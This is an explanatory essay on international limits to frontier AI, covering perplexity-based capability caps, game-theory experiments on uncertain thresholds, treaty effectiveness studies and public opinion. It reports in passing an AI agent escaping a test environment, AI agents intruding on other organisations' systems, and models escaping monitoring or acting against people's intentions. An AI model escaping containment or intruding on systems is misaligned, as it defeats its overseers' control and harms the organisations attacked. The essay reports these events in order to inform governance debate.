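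Some people favor a conditional treaty, which would pause AI development only when AI became clearly dangerous. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that once someone has trained a model with that ability, governments must control every copy. A conditional treaty carries more of this risk, but less would be lost if the fears turned out to be wrong, so governments are more likely to accept it. It could fail if the first clear warning came from a model that was already out of control.

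### A limit agreed among companies

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They presented this as a way to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

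OpenAI says cautious companies need common rules so that they don't fall behind. In September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without these provisions, a company would have little more assurance about its rivals than it had under the Seoul commitments.

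OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity is low when the model gives a high probability to the piece that comes next. If the model always gives the correct piece a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, and at 50% it is 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

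*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had made the case for this measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of the intelligence that other methods then put to use. Perplexity also usually falls when a better algorithm produces a more capable model with the same compute, an improvement that a compute threshold would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who therefore thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than compute alone.

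On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) identifies three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of general ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

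Companies could also easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

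*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating on such a limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

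Loss per piece is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 150, their losses per piece are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to object to a crude version of the measure, but an independent body could easily fix the problem by testing every model on the same texts and measuring the loss per character.

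Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, even an incomplete one, because companies could improve the standard over time. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If the limit later ended, or one company broke it, these unused methods could produce a very fast jump in AI ability. They would restrict research into such methods too, which brings their plan closer to the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

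Kaplan would measure three things in addition to loss: the model's general ability after all its training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit that combined these measures would be much harder to evade. But each one requires access to the model or to the company's internal work, whereas an inspector can count chips from outside the company. To enforce such a limit, governments would first need to obtain that access, including in each other's countries.

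## Laboratory experiments and studies of many treaties

It is hard to judge from history how much evidence of danger would persuade governments to limit AI, because several causes usually change at once. The partial test ban followed years of evidence about fallout, but it also followed the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China. Economists can change one factor at a time in laboratory experiments, and other researchers have compared many treaties statistically.

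### A game about avoiding disaster

In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy poker chips for a common pool, and another €20 that could cover losses but not buy chips. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the pool ended below a threshold of 150 chips, every player lost €15.

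After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money:

1. Each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither was binding.
2. All ten players saw the proposals and pledges.
3. The players chose how many chips to buy, all at the same time.
4. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a spinning wheel on the screen then set it.

If everyone bought 15 chips, each player spent €6 and went home with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each went home with €16. The economists ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each.

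| What the players knew | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Average total proposed | Average total bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

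Both failures in the first version happened because one player in the group bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, all twenty groups suffered the disaster, though four had reduced its probability slightly, to between 80% and 93%.

Uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 that prevention cost each player. Uncertainty about the threshold changed the incentives. Once a group had 100 chips, each further chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, on top of the usual 5 cents, but an expensive chip cost €1. The chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the players were back in a prisoner's dilemma.

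When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed, 82% bought fewer. Many of these students said afterwards that they had made their proposals to encourage others to give. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the climate talks, where governments endorsed a limit of 2°C in 2009 and then pledged too little to meet it.

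### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how narrow the range must be for an expensive chip to pay for itself. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip within it reduces the chance of disaster by 1/R. Disaster would cost the buyer €15, so the chip is worth 15/R euros to them, plus the usual 5 cents. An expensive chip costs €1, so 15/R must be at least 0.95, which means R can be at most about 15.8.

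| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed roughly where the formula predicted. In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. The fall from eight safe groups to four was not statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups.

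Most improvements in evidence would therefore have little effect on behaviour in this game. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a great scientific achievement, but it would not make any group safer. Vague warnings still have some value. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of this research, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

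AI looks much more like the version of the game with the wide range. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be for people to lose control of it, and the compute limits in proposed treaties run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. If the game is a good guide, the scientific panels would help more by working out where the danger starts than by refining estimates of how bad it could be.

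The size of the loss also matters. If the disaster cost each player €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from about 16 chips to 158, and even the range from 100 to 200 would fall on the cooperative side. Two governments that both expected AI to cause human extinction might therefore cooperate without knowing where the threshold was. This fits the claim that a halt on superintelligence would be fairly stable between such governments.

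The game leaves out a lot that matters in an AI race. The students risked only a few euros and knew the exact odds, which nobody knows for AI. All ten players were equal, whereas two countries dominate AI. Having fewer players might make cooperation easier, since Barrett and Dannenberg expected free-riding to be more tempting in larger groups. But a state that builds more powerful AI may gain a lead over its rival, while the students gained no advantage over one another by going past the threshold.

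*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to that situation. The researchers recruited people online and paired them in a race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development, and each could see the other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, adding the 10% version after preregistering the other two. Players who chose unsafe development endangered only their own winnings. A real AI catastrophe could also harm the cautious side, and the experiment cannot show how people would respond to that.

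### What 224 studies found about treaties

Laboratory games have no foreign ministries or parliaments, so it helps to study real treaties too. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first synthesis of quantitative research on what treaties have achieved. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

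To combine results on subjects as different as child labour and trade, the team converted them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is. It shows how clearly an effect can be distinguished from chance, not how large it is. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives a Z of 2, but the same effect in a bigger study with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z of 4.

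*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some treaties were associated with harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic rewards and then faced few consequences for ignoring it.

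The team also compared design features in the treaties outside trade and finance.

| Feature | What the studies showed |
|---|---|
| Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion | Associated with greater effect |
| Procedures for complaints | No association |
| Oversight | No association |
| Transparency | No association |
| More countries in the negotiations | Some sign of smaller effects |

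For the last row, Nautilus gives fewer than about five countries as the more effective group size. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large conferences working by consensus weaken a text to accommodate everyone, much as Russia weakened the mandate on autonomous weapons. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists policy field, enforcement and the number of countries as planned comparisons, so the researchers did not simply choose these because they looked striking afterwards.

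The main weakness of these studies is that governments choose which treaties to write and join. They may accept sanctions mostly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding sanctions to a different treaty would not make it work. Trade treaties have a similar advantage, because each member usually wants the market access the treaty offers. Researchers can adjust for such choices, but only imperfectly. The 224 studies also cover a small and probably unusual selection of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

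An average can also hide successes. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of mines, even though the treaty has no inspectors. The finding on transparency suggests that reports alone seldom change what governments do, but monitoring can still be useful because members cannot punish cheating they cannot detect.

These results suggest that the Council of Europe's AI convention has poor prospects. It is a human rights treaty, more than fifty countries could take part in the negotiations, and it relies on reporting without penalties. A small group of states that controlled access to advanced chips would have a better chance, because it could seriously penalize members that broke the rules. The synthesis offers no direct evidence about an agreement between the United States and China alone, because it covered only treaties among three or more countries.

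Its most surprising result is that studies found larger effects when a treaty was signed than when states ratified it, and none when it entered into force. Hoffman thinks that negotiating and signing a treaty changes how officials see a problem. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already started to change their policies. If Hoffman is right, most of the benefit of the Council of Europe's convention would have come when states signed it, so its slow ratification matters less than it seems.

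### Experts who shape what governments want

Hoffman's explanation resembles an older theory about scientists. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas argued that governments facing a complicated new problem often do not know what their interests are, so they turn to experts, whose account of causes and effects shapes what the governments want. Haas called a network of such experts an "epistemic community". Its members share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a commitment to a similar policy. In earlier work on Mediterranean pollution, Haas found that governments became strong supporters of a joint clean-up plan where ecologists had gained access to decision-makers.

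The ozone treaty was one of Haas's examples. Karen Litfin, another political scientist, objected in 1994 that the science available in 1987 did not point to any particular cut in CFCs. In Litfin's account, officials who understood the science chose how to present it and made the case for precaution. Governments did sign before there was proof of global harm, which fits this account. James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar, accepted that experts matter but argued that they succeed by building a winning coalition, so power and bargaining still decide the outcome.

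It is also hard to tell whether experts influence governments or the reverse. Governments appoint many of the experts, and a government that already wants a treaty may listen to the scientists who favour one. Experts can make agreement harder as well. After 1958, American seismologists' pessimism about detecting underground tests helped strengthen the demand for inspections that the Soviet Union refused.

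*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and how best to deal with them. It predicts that many answers will contradict each other at first, but that talks between the experts would speed up agreement. This is plausible, though untested. Many of the leading experts also work for companies racing to develop AI, unlike most of the scientists who studied the ozone layer. Agreement among scientists also may not extend to their governments. For example, two American researchers helped write the UN panel's report after the US government had voted against the panel.

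### Do disasters change policy?

A disaster can get the attention of people who never read a scientific report. In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared American hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events changed the political agenda more where organised groups were ready to use them. For example, in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, the US Congress passed a law on oil pollution that it had failed to agree on for more than a decade.

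The convention on reporting nuclear accidents also came quickly because the IAEA had done the preparatory work before Chernobyl. But disasters that led to new rules are easier to remember than those that did not. Birkland's cases also concern one country's politics, where a legislature can act on a disaster without worrying that a rival country will exploit its caution.

In writing on AI, a "warning shot" is a limited disaster that alerts governments to a larger danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a warning shot alone would do little to slow a race. In its model, one racer is as dangerous as two, and a worse catastrophe gives a state no more reason to wait. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each side believed its own AI was safer than its rival's. It would help only if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers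 pay for the harm they cause.

There is little evidence to settle the matter for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question the conditions under which warning shots lead to useful change, and suggests studying historical cases. Leaders drew different conclusions from the incidents of 2026, in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, while President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

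### The public's response to AI incidents

Focus groups suggest that an actual incident persuades some people who are not persuaded by warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that experts' much-publicised warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. In late July 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about catastrophic risk that cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that these messages were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

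This was a small study without random assignment, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script. Participants heard the story in a prepared message, whereas most people would come across it among other news, if at all.

National polls give a less dramatic picture. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March, before the incidents. The question was about daily life, so it could have missed a growing fear of catastrophe. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Support for regulation was also high before the attack on Hugging Face. In June, voters polled for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered.

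The wording of a question can affect poll results more than any event. In two September polls taken about a week apart, 55% of Americans told CBS News that AI companies should slow down or stop, while 77% told Quinnipiac the same. Hendrix points out that Quinnipiac's question added "until their safety can be evaluated".

Questions about China have a similar effect. About eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could support both aims in that poll, but a Politico poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Americans were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity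 (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

The best multi-country evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries conducted in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Overall, putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either other feature.

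People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Public support for international rules is therefore weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most. Respondents with high incomes, higher education and managerial or professional jobs also favoured safety less strongly than others. These respondents are probably more like policymakers.

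Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask how people would feel about limits that also bound their country's main rival, but the focus groups give a hint. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.
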